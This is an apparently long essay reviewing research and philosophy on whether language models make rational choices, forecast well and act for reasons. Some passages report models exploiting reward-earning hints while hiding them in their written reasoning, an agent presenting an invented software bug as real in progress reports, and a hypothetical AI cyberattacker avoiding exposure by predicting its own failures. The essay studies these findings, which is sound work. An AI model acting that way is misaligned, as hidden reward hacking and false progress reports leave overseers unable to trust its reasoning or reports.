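Qwen3 also strongly preferred a gamble with known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds. People show the same tendency, which psychologists call ambiguity aversion. A single choice like this can be consistent, because someone who thinks the unknown odds are also about 50–50 can pick either gamble. But preferring the known odds both when red wins and when black wins is inconsistent, because red and black can't both be less than 50% likely.

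*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks without knowing that two pay more at first but lose money over time. All five models beat the people, and four came close to the best standard strategies. Most models also beat people at a card-sorting task in which the rules change without warning.

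Results were more mixed when players could see the odds. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and the player bets on the colour. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek scored higher than people, GPT-4o matched them, and Gemini did worse. All five nearly always picked the more common colour, which people often failed to do. But people changed their bets with the odds, staking around 25% when the split was 6 to 4 and much more when it was lopsided. O4-mini and DeepSeek staked around 90% whatever the split.

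Li and colleagues treat the human pattern as more flexible. Whether it is also more rational depends on what the player wants. To maximise the average score, one should bet as much as possible whenever the odds are better than even, so o4-mini and DeepSeek were close to the best strategy. But suppose that winnings carry over and bets pay even money. A player who stakes 90% each time and wins once and loses once is left with 19% of what they had. The stake that makes money grow fastest over many rounds is 20% at 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1, which is closer to what people did. (A player with this goal is also maximising expected utility, with a utility function that rises more slowly as wealth grows.)

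*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a much wider set of tests and compared models' scores with human scores from earlier research. The stronger models did better than people at scientific reasoning and were less prone to most decision-making biases. People did better at logical reasoning, including deduction and reasoning about causes. Most of the models tested are now old (GPT-4o is among the newer ones), so the human lead in logic is weak evidence about current systems.

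People also did better at most of the strategic games, scoring 0.72. Only one model scored higher, at 0.78. Zhou and colleagues conclude that games are too complex for most models, but at least some of the low scores may instead reflect models' willingness to cooperate. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Zhou and colleagues count betrayal in a single round as rational, so a cooperative model loses marks. The same models did better than people in games where cooperation earned marks.

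### Changes of wording and mood

If someone's preferences are stable, irrelevant details shouldn't change their choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested this in 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In about 140,000 trials, the models chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts encouraged them to think of the purchase as a pleasure and others as a practical task. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the more expensive product when encouraged to think of the purchase as a pleasure. The effect was not reliably smaller in larger models or when models wrote out their reasoning.

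Some of the prompts contain useful information, so this apparent inconsistency may be partly justified. A shopper considering an upgrade probably wants something different from one who wants a replacement without overpaying, so a good assistant should treat them differently. The prompt that called the purchase a treat had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248% compared with its practical counterpart.

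Comparing payment by gift card with payment from a checking account is a cleaner test, because the prompts specify that the shopper keeps any unspent balance either way. The effect is smaller, at 36%, but harder to justify. People show similar effects, so it doesn't distinguish models from humans.

Sun and colleagues found that the models made human-like choices but usually did not weigh price and quality as the theory they were testing predicts people do. According to that theory, thinking of a purchase as a pleasure makes price matter less and quality matter more. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes.

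Tak and colleagues looked at emotion instead. In studies of people, fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger tends to increase it. When prompted to feel fear, Qwen3 almost never gambled, however good the odds. When prompted to feel anger, it sometimes gambled even when it would lose on average. These effects are in the same direction as in people but far more extreme.

In an illustration of this behaviour, the model works out that it should gamble but declines because the user wants it to show fear. This is closer to an actor playing a frightened character than to a person whose fear has clouded their judgement. Tak and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity directly by adding a pattern associated with an emotion. The effects were smaller and less reliable but more human-like, since the model's choices still depended on the odds. Both methods slightly reduced how often the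 model's choices satisfied the axioms.

### Knowing what one can do

A good decision also depends on knowing one's own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they were more likely to solve.

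Being well calibrated is a different skill from telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. In a city where it rains on 20% of days, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a wet day from a dry one. The models had roughly the opposite problem, because their predictions somewhat distinguished harder tasks from easier ones but overestimated how often they would succeed.

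In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts. A model could decline a contract, as Hampton's monkeys could decline a memory test, or accept it, earning $1 if it solved the task and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. A model that thinks it has an 80% chance of solving each task expects to make 60 cents per contract, so it accepts them all, but on average it breaks even.

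Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half, which increased its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. Every model in the study, including these two, made choices roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given its own estimates, but those estimates rested on false beliefs about itself.

Models' estimates did not generally improve on longer tasks. When models worked through real software problems and updated their estimates after each step, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models with reasoning did no better than those without. But people wouldn't necessarily do better. Barkan and colleagues cite research on trivia and drawings in which models predicted their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better.

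### Forecasting against people

Forecasting tournaments are a good test of belief because the events haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. The human benchmark is usually superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

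In February 2026, people were still ahead of AI at forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced a benchmark called FutureEval and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The gap has since closed faster than projected. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of bots against a team of professionals. A negative score means the bots did worse.

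| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so it could easily be chance. The margin of error, calculated from the p-value, is about six points either way, so either team could still have had a real advantage too small for this sample to detect. But a 20-point gap like the one a year earlier would have shown up.

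The best individual people are still ahead of the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The team result also depends on which bots are included. The team in the table had the ten best bots, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often involve one-off events.

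The main weakness is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would compare on later questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time and has planned a new round of human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with past human performance rather than with people forecasting now. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, since superforecasting is its business, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus results are useful because they don't depend on the 2024 forecasts.

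Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line* that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on market questions, so a forecaster could do well by copying it. In his analysis, none of the 527 human and AI entrants had clearly beaten the price by August. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. AI could still be level with people on these questions, but a high score on them isn't strong evidence of independent judgement.

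Then in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had cautioned in August that such tournaments are closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

Earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters deserve less weight because many came from backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome can leak to the model.

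Telling the Future argues that AI's main advantage is that it doesn't need to take shortcuts. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take the author a week, and it can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. If human heuristics are a response to limited time, as Simon thought, then a system that can do far more in the same time has less need for them. The paper adds that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, grow too confident in their reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

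Decisions also require more than predicting what will happen, because to calculate an action's expected utility, we need to know what would happen *if* we took it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November that AI had matched or beaten top people on standard questions. It also reported that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts its author spoke to thought that AI was still behind superforecasters on these questions. So AI's results in forecasting tournaments don't yet show that it can match people at the kind of forecasting that decisions depend on.

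### Why the findings conflict

Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models had less rational preferences, while Tak and colleagues found that models with reasoning had more rational ones. This may be because they tested different generations of model, but Sun and colleagues also tested recent models and found that reasoning didn't reliably help. The type of question probably matters as well. A model can do calculations with a gamble's stated odds and payouts, but it has no way to calculate how much a stranger cares about good jam.

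Another reason is that many of the test questions are famous. Zhou and colleagues warn that the models' training data may have included similar questionnaires, so the models could be repeating answers from it. This could distort the results in either direction, because a textbook that explains the Allais choices gives both the consistent answers and the popular ones. Li and colleagues reworded their tasks and changed the payoffs to reduce the problem, and forecasting tournaments avoid it almost entirely.

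Results also depend on the role a prompt assigns. Bini and colleagues made models somewhat more rational by telling them to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility, and Tak and colleagues made a model extremely cautious by telling it to be afraid. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews research showing that models don't always stick to an assigned persona and may turn it into a stereotype. So a finding that a model is risk-averse may be true only of the model with that prompt.

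Some disagreements between studies come from how researchers measure things. Li and colleagues concluded that models distort probabilities more than people do, whereas Tak and colleagues found almost no distortion in Qwen3. But Li and colleagues estimated distortion from players' choices, and a player who always bets on the more common colour, which is the best strategy, can seem to believe that a 60% chance is nearly certain.

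### Coherent choices and good ends

A system could score perfectly on all these tests and still have no goals worth pursuing. The axioms allow any utility function. Someone who always preferred more suffering to less, and ranked every lottery accordingly, would obey all four, and no money pump would work on him. Accurate beliefs about doses are as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor, so accuracy doesn't ensure good goals either.

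Becoming more rational in this sense can make a badly motivated agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an AI system told to carry out a cyberattack. A failed attempt might expose the system, but if it can predict its own failures, it can avoid attempts that are likely to fail.

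## Acting for reasons and choosing ends

Tests of consistency and calibration measure what an agent chooses and how sure it is, but not whether it chose for a reason or could ask if its goal was worth having. Philosophers who think that reason sets humans apart usually mean these two abilities.

### Three responses to the cold

Suppose a house gets cold one evening. The thermostat switches on the boiler, the dog leaves the tiled floor for the rug by the fire, and the owner puts on a jumper. All three responses suit the situation, but they come about in different ways.

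A thermostat closes a circuit when the temperature falls below its setting. It would work just as well at a setting of 5 degrees or 50, and cold is not bad for it. According to an essay in Aeon, describing a thermostat as "deciding" to activate the boiler is just a convenient analogy.

The dog feels cold and wants to be warm. If someone is lying on the rug, it will try the sofa instead. Kant accepted that animals are more than machines and "act in accordance with representations", as *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals* points out. The dog has some idea of the rug, and that idea helps cause it to go there. But Kant denied that animals are aware of their own representations in the way people can be.

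The owner can put on the jumper because she takes the cold to be a reason to do so. She could see that other considerations outweigh it, for example if she is about to go for a run. She might also put on the jumper for a different reason, such as that her aunt knitted it and is coming to dinner. An onlooker would see the same action either way. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without having done it for that reason. The reason she sees for wearing the jumper must also be what leads her to put it on. (Some critics of autonomous weapons object on these grounds that a machine could attack a lawful target but never for the right reasons.)

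Today's AI systems are more like the dog than the thermostat. As examples of something closer to actual reasoning, the Aeon essay gives a crow that makes a hook to reach grubs and a chess program that sacrifices its queen to set up checkmate. Both choose means to a goal, but neither seems to evaluate whether it should have that goal.

### Laws, endorsement and wanting to want

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *representation* of laws. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it. The owner of the cold house can adopt a principle, such as wearing more clothes before burning more gas, and act on it because she accepts it. She can also ask whether everyone could act on it. Kant's own example is a shopkeeper who charges every customer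 the same price. He might do this because it is honest or because a reputation for honesty is good for business, and we can't tell which from his prices alone.

*Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals* describes this standard as demanding, because governing oneself by the representation of a law requires a substantial kind of self-consciousness. As part of its evidence that some animals still meet the standard, the paper cites experiments in which dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. According to the paper, it is hard to see why a violation of autonomy would have this effect on a creature that wasn't rational. But a dog doesn't need to represent a law to itself to learn that its actions make no difference, so the experiments are weak evidence for reason in Kant's sense.

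Christine Korsgaard develops Kant's idea in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and a desire becomes a reason only if they can endorse it on reflection. The owner may notice that she wants to turn up the heating, remember that her flatmate can't afford a bigger bill, and decide not to. In Korsgaard's view, people decide whether to endorse a desire by appealing to how they see themselves, for example as a friend or a parent. The dog can have conflicting desires, such as wanting both the rug and its dinner, but it will act on whichever is stronger.

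Harry Frankfurt gave a similar account in 1971 using desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean. The other takes the drug without caring which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt called a creature like the second addict a wanton, and thought it could reason well about how to get what it wanted but wasn't a person.

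Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a second-order desire should have special authority. If it is just another desire, the addict could have a third-order desire to stop caring about staying clean, and so on without end. Korsgaard answers that reflection stops at a principle or identity one can endorse, but a sceptic can ask what makes that endorsement more than another attitude.

People also do many things without reflecting, as when the owner reaches for her jumper while talking on the phone. These accounts are therefore more plausible as descriptions of what people *can* do than of what they do each time they act. That makes them hard to test on a machine. A language model may write that it has reconsidered its desires only because its training data contains many passages in which people write such things.

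### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is the best-known argument that a computer could behave perfectly without understanding anything. An English speaker who knows no Chinese is alone in a locked room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, which, unknown to him, include a story and questions about it. He follows an English rulebook that identifies characters by their shapes and specifies which ones to pass back. The rules are so good that people outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what the questions are about or even that he is answering questions.

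Searle later set out the reasoning behind the example in steps:

1. Programs work on symbols according to their form, or syntax.
2. Minds have thoughts with meaning, or semantics.
3. Syntax isn't enough, on its own, to produce semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program isn't enough, on its own, to produce a mind.

The room is meant to support the third step. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. If the people outside asked why he wanted a blanket, he might pass back the characters for "because I was cold" without having treated the cold as a reason for anything.

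According to the systems reply, the whole system, made up of the man, the rulebook and the paper he uses for notes, may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the entire system but still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant.

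Defenders of the systems reply answer that a man who had memorised such a rulebook might have two sets of abilities in one head, so the English speaker's ignorance would not show that the Chinese-answering part understood nothing. Our intuitions about a rulebook that could sustain any conversation are also hard to trust, because it would be unimaginably large and a person might need centuries to produce one reply. Searle's example shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about. To conclude that nothing in the room understands, one must already assume that the man is the only candidate.

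In 1950, Alan Turing replied to a related objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew it had done so. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a person thinks is to *be* that person. Since we can't do that, we follow the polite convention that everyone thinks, and he suggested treating a machine that could converse convincingly the same way.

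Turing's reply is stronger as a point about evidence than as an account of thinking. We have more evidence about other people than their conversation, because they have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did. But researchers can now examine and change what happens inside a language model while it answers, so they don't have to rely on conversation alone either.

### Choosing, judging and having something at stake

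Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which is calculation that can be programmed into a machine, from choosing, which is the product of judgement and draws on what a person has lived through and cares about. A thermostat can decide, in this sense, when to run the boiler. A parent choosing whether to spend money on heating or on a child's school trip may have no common unit in which to measure the two.

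Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might reach correct verdicts in court, but argued that we still shouldn't let it judge cases, because its verdicts would rest on a basis that no human being should accept. This part of his argument is moral, so improving the machines would not refute it.

The claim that machines can't choose is easier to dispute. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. His second point describes language models well, because nobody writes the rules they end up using, and it removes one reason for thinking that a machine only carries out its programmer's decisions. But surprising behavior isn't necessarily chosen, since dice rolls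 are surprising too, and Weizenbaum could reply that training on people's words doesn't give a machine people's experiences.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts reckoning with judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers do extremely well. Judgement, for Smith, is thought answerable to the world, by someone committed to getting things right and acting responsibly. A driving system might label a shape as a child without caring whether there is a child in the road. Borrowing a phrase from John Haugeland, Smith says a thinker has to "give a damn". He thinks that neither rule-based AI nor machine learning has produced a machine that does, though he doesn't claim to prove that no machine ever could.

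Daniel Dennett would reply by asking how we establish that anyone gives a damn. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We can use physics, we can use our knowledge of what its designer built it to do, or we can treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do. He called the last of these the intentional stance. It is the only practical way for most people to predict a good chess program, because nobody can follow its circuits. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour in a wide range of situations, the system has beliefs and desires in the same sense as anything else does. A thermostat technically qualifies, but describing it this way adds almost nothing to knowing how it works.

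On Dennett's view, whether a driving system cares about children depends on whether it looks for them, brakes for them and corrects its own errors about them in unfamiliar conditions. Smith can still object that a system could do all this without holding itself responsible for getting it right. Some current systems don't meet even Dennett's standard very well. Sun and colleagues found that a shopping assistant's preferences changed when a prompt mentioned a gift card, which makes it hard to say what the assistant wants.

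Hubert Dreyfus traced human intelligence to our bodies and needs. According to the Aeon essay, he held that our bodies shape which actions are open to us and our needs organise our goals, so we can tell what matters in a situation. Unlike the thermostat, the owner of the house has a reason to get warm, because the cold can hurt her.

In *Thinking the Human(ities) in the Age of AI*, Davies uses Hannah Arendt's distinction between knowing, which produces storable facts, and thinking, which includes choosing what to think about and whether to act on it. Because people die, their time is limited, and spending it on one question rather than another expresses a view about what is worthwhile. Davies concludes that deciding what knowledge means will remain a human task unless chatbots become able to die and to evaluate what they do in light of their deaths.

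Many of our reasons probably arise from our needs. But mortality can't be required for having reasons. An immortal person would still have a reason to take her hand out of a fire. People also act for reasons in which they have no personal stake, as when someone plants an oak that will shade only strangers. If limited time makes choices meaningful, then a machine with limited computing power has to make trade-offs too, although it might not care how they turn out.

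Functionalists reply that a need could exist in something that isn't alive. In a chapter of Kim and Schönecker (2022), *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, Tobias Schlicht explains that functionalists identify each mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. On this view, any state that plays the same role as hunger is hunger, and it could occur in different materials. A robot that monitored its battery, gave up other tasks as the charge fell and learned to avoid places without sockets would have something like a need for electricity.

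Critics answer that hunger also feels bad, and that something could play its role without feeling like anything. Schlicht describes another criticism, which the Kant scholar Henry Allison made in response to a reading of Kant as an early functionalist. Allison argues that a procedure for turning raw input into reliable output leaves out the self-conscious character of thought, which for Kant is essential. It may be impossible to test whether a machine's inner states feel like anything, but experiments can investigate whether it has any access to those states and whether the reasons it gives are the ones it acted on.

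### Do stated reasons cause the answers?

People's explanations of their own choices are less reliable than they seem. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured those further to the right, choosing the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually all denied its influence when the researchers asked whether it might have affected them.

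Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own actions with general theories about why someone would do such a thing, much as an observer would. The stockings are a special case, though. There was no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason the shoppers gave was bound to be wrong.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch on no more than about a quarter of these trials. On the rest, they explained a choice they had never made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

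It also affects moral opinions. In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with various moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said. This challenges the view that people's moral reasons generally produce their moral judgements, but it shows only that people can invent reasons for an answer they didn't give. Their original answers may still have had reasons behind them.

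Researchers test language models by giving them a hint and checking whether they mention using it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

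*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and warns that searching it for certain words can mislead. A model might, for example, go through the options again because of the hint and then report that process accurately. The results also depend on the model. The research overview in *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without reasoning, though it used only hints about what the user believed.

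Models can also misdescribe work they did correctly. In another Anthropic study from 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by using one internal pathway to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1.

Testing whether a model can ever detect its own internal states requires knowing what those states are, so Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put known states into models. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as bread, and added it to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best settings. The production models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. Opus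 4.1 also often detected the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words.

Lindsey cautions that the rest of a model's description may be invented. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models and found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. This ability to detect something without reliably identifying it is similar to the "memory flag" that Hampton thought monkeys might have.

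One of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles choice blindness. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated answer on its behalf, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into its activity before the planted answer, the model tended to accept the answer as intentional and invented an explanation for why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the planted answer didn't have the same effect. The model therefore seems to check an answer against a record of what it had been about to say, even though the reason it gives can be made up.

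Injections are artificial, and models never encounter them in training. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the thoughts that models form on their own. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Combinations of a few of these patterns at a time make up what they call the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

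The researchers then swapped one pattern for another. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space, although the model never wrote it. When they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps changed the answer to fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. So an unspoken step in the model's reasoning can cause its answer.

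What a model reports can also differ from what guides its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, its answer was French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The results were similar across eight passages.

There is some evidence that written reasoning also helps a model reach its answers. When the researchers removed the strongest patterns from Sonnet 4.5's J-space, the model did much worse on school maths problems if it had to answer straight away than if it could write out its steps. They think it was using the written steps to hold what it would otherwise have had to keep in its J-space.

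The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory of human consciousness on which this research draws. In that theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery a landmark but list several differences between Claude and people. Claude has no body or enduring memory of its own past, and its sense of self is different. They also note that people's genuine introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking, and suspect the same may be true of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and acknowledge that their method detects mainly concepts that a single word can name.

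The percentages in these studies cannot be compared directly, because a model that mentions a hint 25% of the time and a person who notices a switched photograph 25% of the time are failing at different tasks. The models in the hint study also wrote their reasoning before answering, while the shoppers explained their choices afterwards.

But these experiments do show that a machine's false explanations of its behavior don't prove that it never acts for reasons. People also give false explanations, and they do act for reasons. This similarity doesn't show that models have whatever lets people act for reasons, because two agents can make the same mistake even if only one of them understands what it is saying.

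### Whether reason can set ends

David Hume thought reason could never choose an ultimate goal. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he called reason "the slave of the passions". By reasoning, the owner of the house can work out that a jumper will warm her, or that the fire she is enjoying has filled the room with carbon monoxide. But reasoning can't make her want to be warm or stay alive. Hume even held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. This preference would be monstrous, but it wouldn't be a mistake in reasoning.

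The main support for Hume's view is that facts don't seem to motivate people who don't care about them. Telling a man that his neighbour is freezing will get him to share his firewood only if he already wants, say, to help or to look generous.

Kant thought that reason could also tell us what to aim at. His example is someone who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, so the borrower can't consistently want everyone to act on his principle. Kant concluded that reason forbids the false promise whatever the borrower wants. He thought reason also requires us to treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means.

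Humeans reply that a borrower who doesn't mind making an exception for himself isn't contradicting himself. Kantians have to show that he is irrational and not just selfish, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has shown this. But Hume's view has difficulty explaining why some people feel they have *discovered* that a goal wasn't worth having. The Aeon essay follows Kant and Hegel in treating this as the main difference between people and the agents of decision theory. People have many projects and principles, no single one of which determines the rest, and they revise them when they conflict.

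A language model's aims come from training. For Hume, this would not make them less real or less rational than ours, since people don't reason their way to their ultimate aims either. Evolution gave the owner her dislike of cold, and her parents may have given her a dislike of waste. A Humean could still doubt that a model wants anything, because it may not have anything like a passion.

If training fixes a machine's aims and the machine can only look for ways to achieve them, then on Kant's view it isn't governing itself, however good the aims are. A person who never questioned what her parents taught her wouldn't be governing herself either, but she could start questioning it.

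An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how hard this test can be to apply. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles, drawn from Anthropic's written constitution for its models, whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They then tested it, without asking for reflection, on 27 cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The model's average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in its J-space. When the researchers removed these and related patterns, the score rose to 0.22.

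The model's representation of certain principles therefore seems to have made it more honest, which is closer to what Kant called acting from the representation of a law than to how a thermostat works. But Anthropic chose the principles, and the training taught the model to apply them, not to work out whether it should accept them. Hume would see no deep difference between this training and a good upbringing.

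The two views raise different concerns for developers. If Hume is right, a machine with a bad ultimate aim could correct all its false beliefs and still see nothing wrong with the aim, so its developers have to give it a good one. If Kant is right, a machine that could truly reason about its ends might reject the ones its developers had given it. Kant would expect any fully rational being to recognise the same moral law, but whether greater intelligence would lead to better ends is a separate question. A machine able to reject bad aims by reasoning might also reject good ones.

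## Judgement that rules cannot fully specify

Someone with good aims still has to work out what those aims require in a particular case. A parent who wants to treat her children fairly has to decide whether to give them equal amounts or give more to the one who needs it. Many philosophers think we could not make such decisions just by following rules. They call correct moral judgement codifiable if someone could write it down as rules that a person without judgement could apply. If it is not codifiable, a machine that only followed rules might never judge well.

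### Why rules run out

Aristotle observed that young people can become good at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom deals with particular situations, which people learn about only through experience. He also argued that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is always correct. When a law gives the wrong result in a case its author didn't foresee, a good judge corrects it by deciding as the author would have if present, which Aristotle called equity. Aquinas later gave the example of a besieged city with a law that its gates must stay shut. If the enemy is chasing the city's own defenders toward the gates, obeying the law would defeat its purpose.

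Kant gave a more general argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). To apply a rule, a person has to recognise that a case falls under it. If this took a second rule, they would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. At some point, they must judge without a rule. Kant called judgement a talent that people can practise but can't learn from instruction, and noted that a doctor or judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. His argument allows for moral rules, but applying them would still take judgement.

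Suppose a school nurse has a rule never to tell parents what pupils tell her in confidence. A diabetic boy tells her that he has stopped taking his insulin, so she adds an exception for pupils in danger. But smoking is dangerous too, and if she reported every pupil who smoked, they would stop confiding in her, so she narrows the exception to serious and immediate danger. The next pupil is in serious danger because his father beats him. Telling his parents could make things worse, so she decides to call social services whenever the danger comes from a parent. Then a girl in the same position begs the nurse to ring her mother, who knows nothing about the beatings and could take her somewhere safe that night. The nurse could add an exception for parents she can trust, but she would still have to judge whether she can trust this one.

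This doesn't prove that every list of exceptions would fail, since a longer one might succeed. But her list already relies on words such as "serious" and "trust", which take judgement to apply, as we would expect from Kant's argument.

John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that any moral code, however subtle, would eventually give an answer that a good person could see was wrong. He thought a good person could decide consistently without a code, and he supported this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, sure that he is doing the same as before. Further instructions might not help, because he could misunderstand those too. People continue the series in the same way because they have had similar training and share a sense of what counts as "the same", and McDowell thought that moral consistency needed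 no firmer basis.

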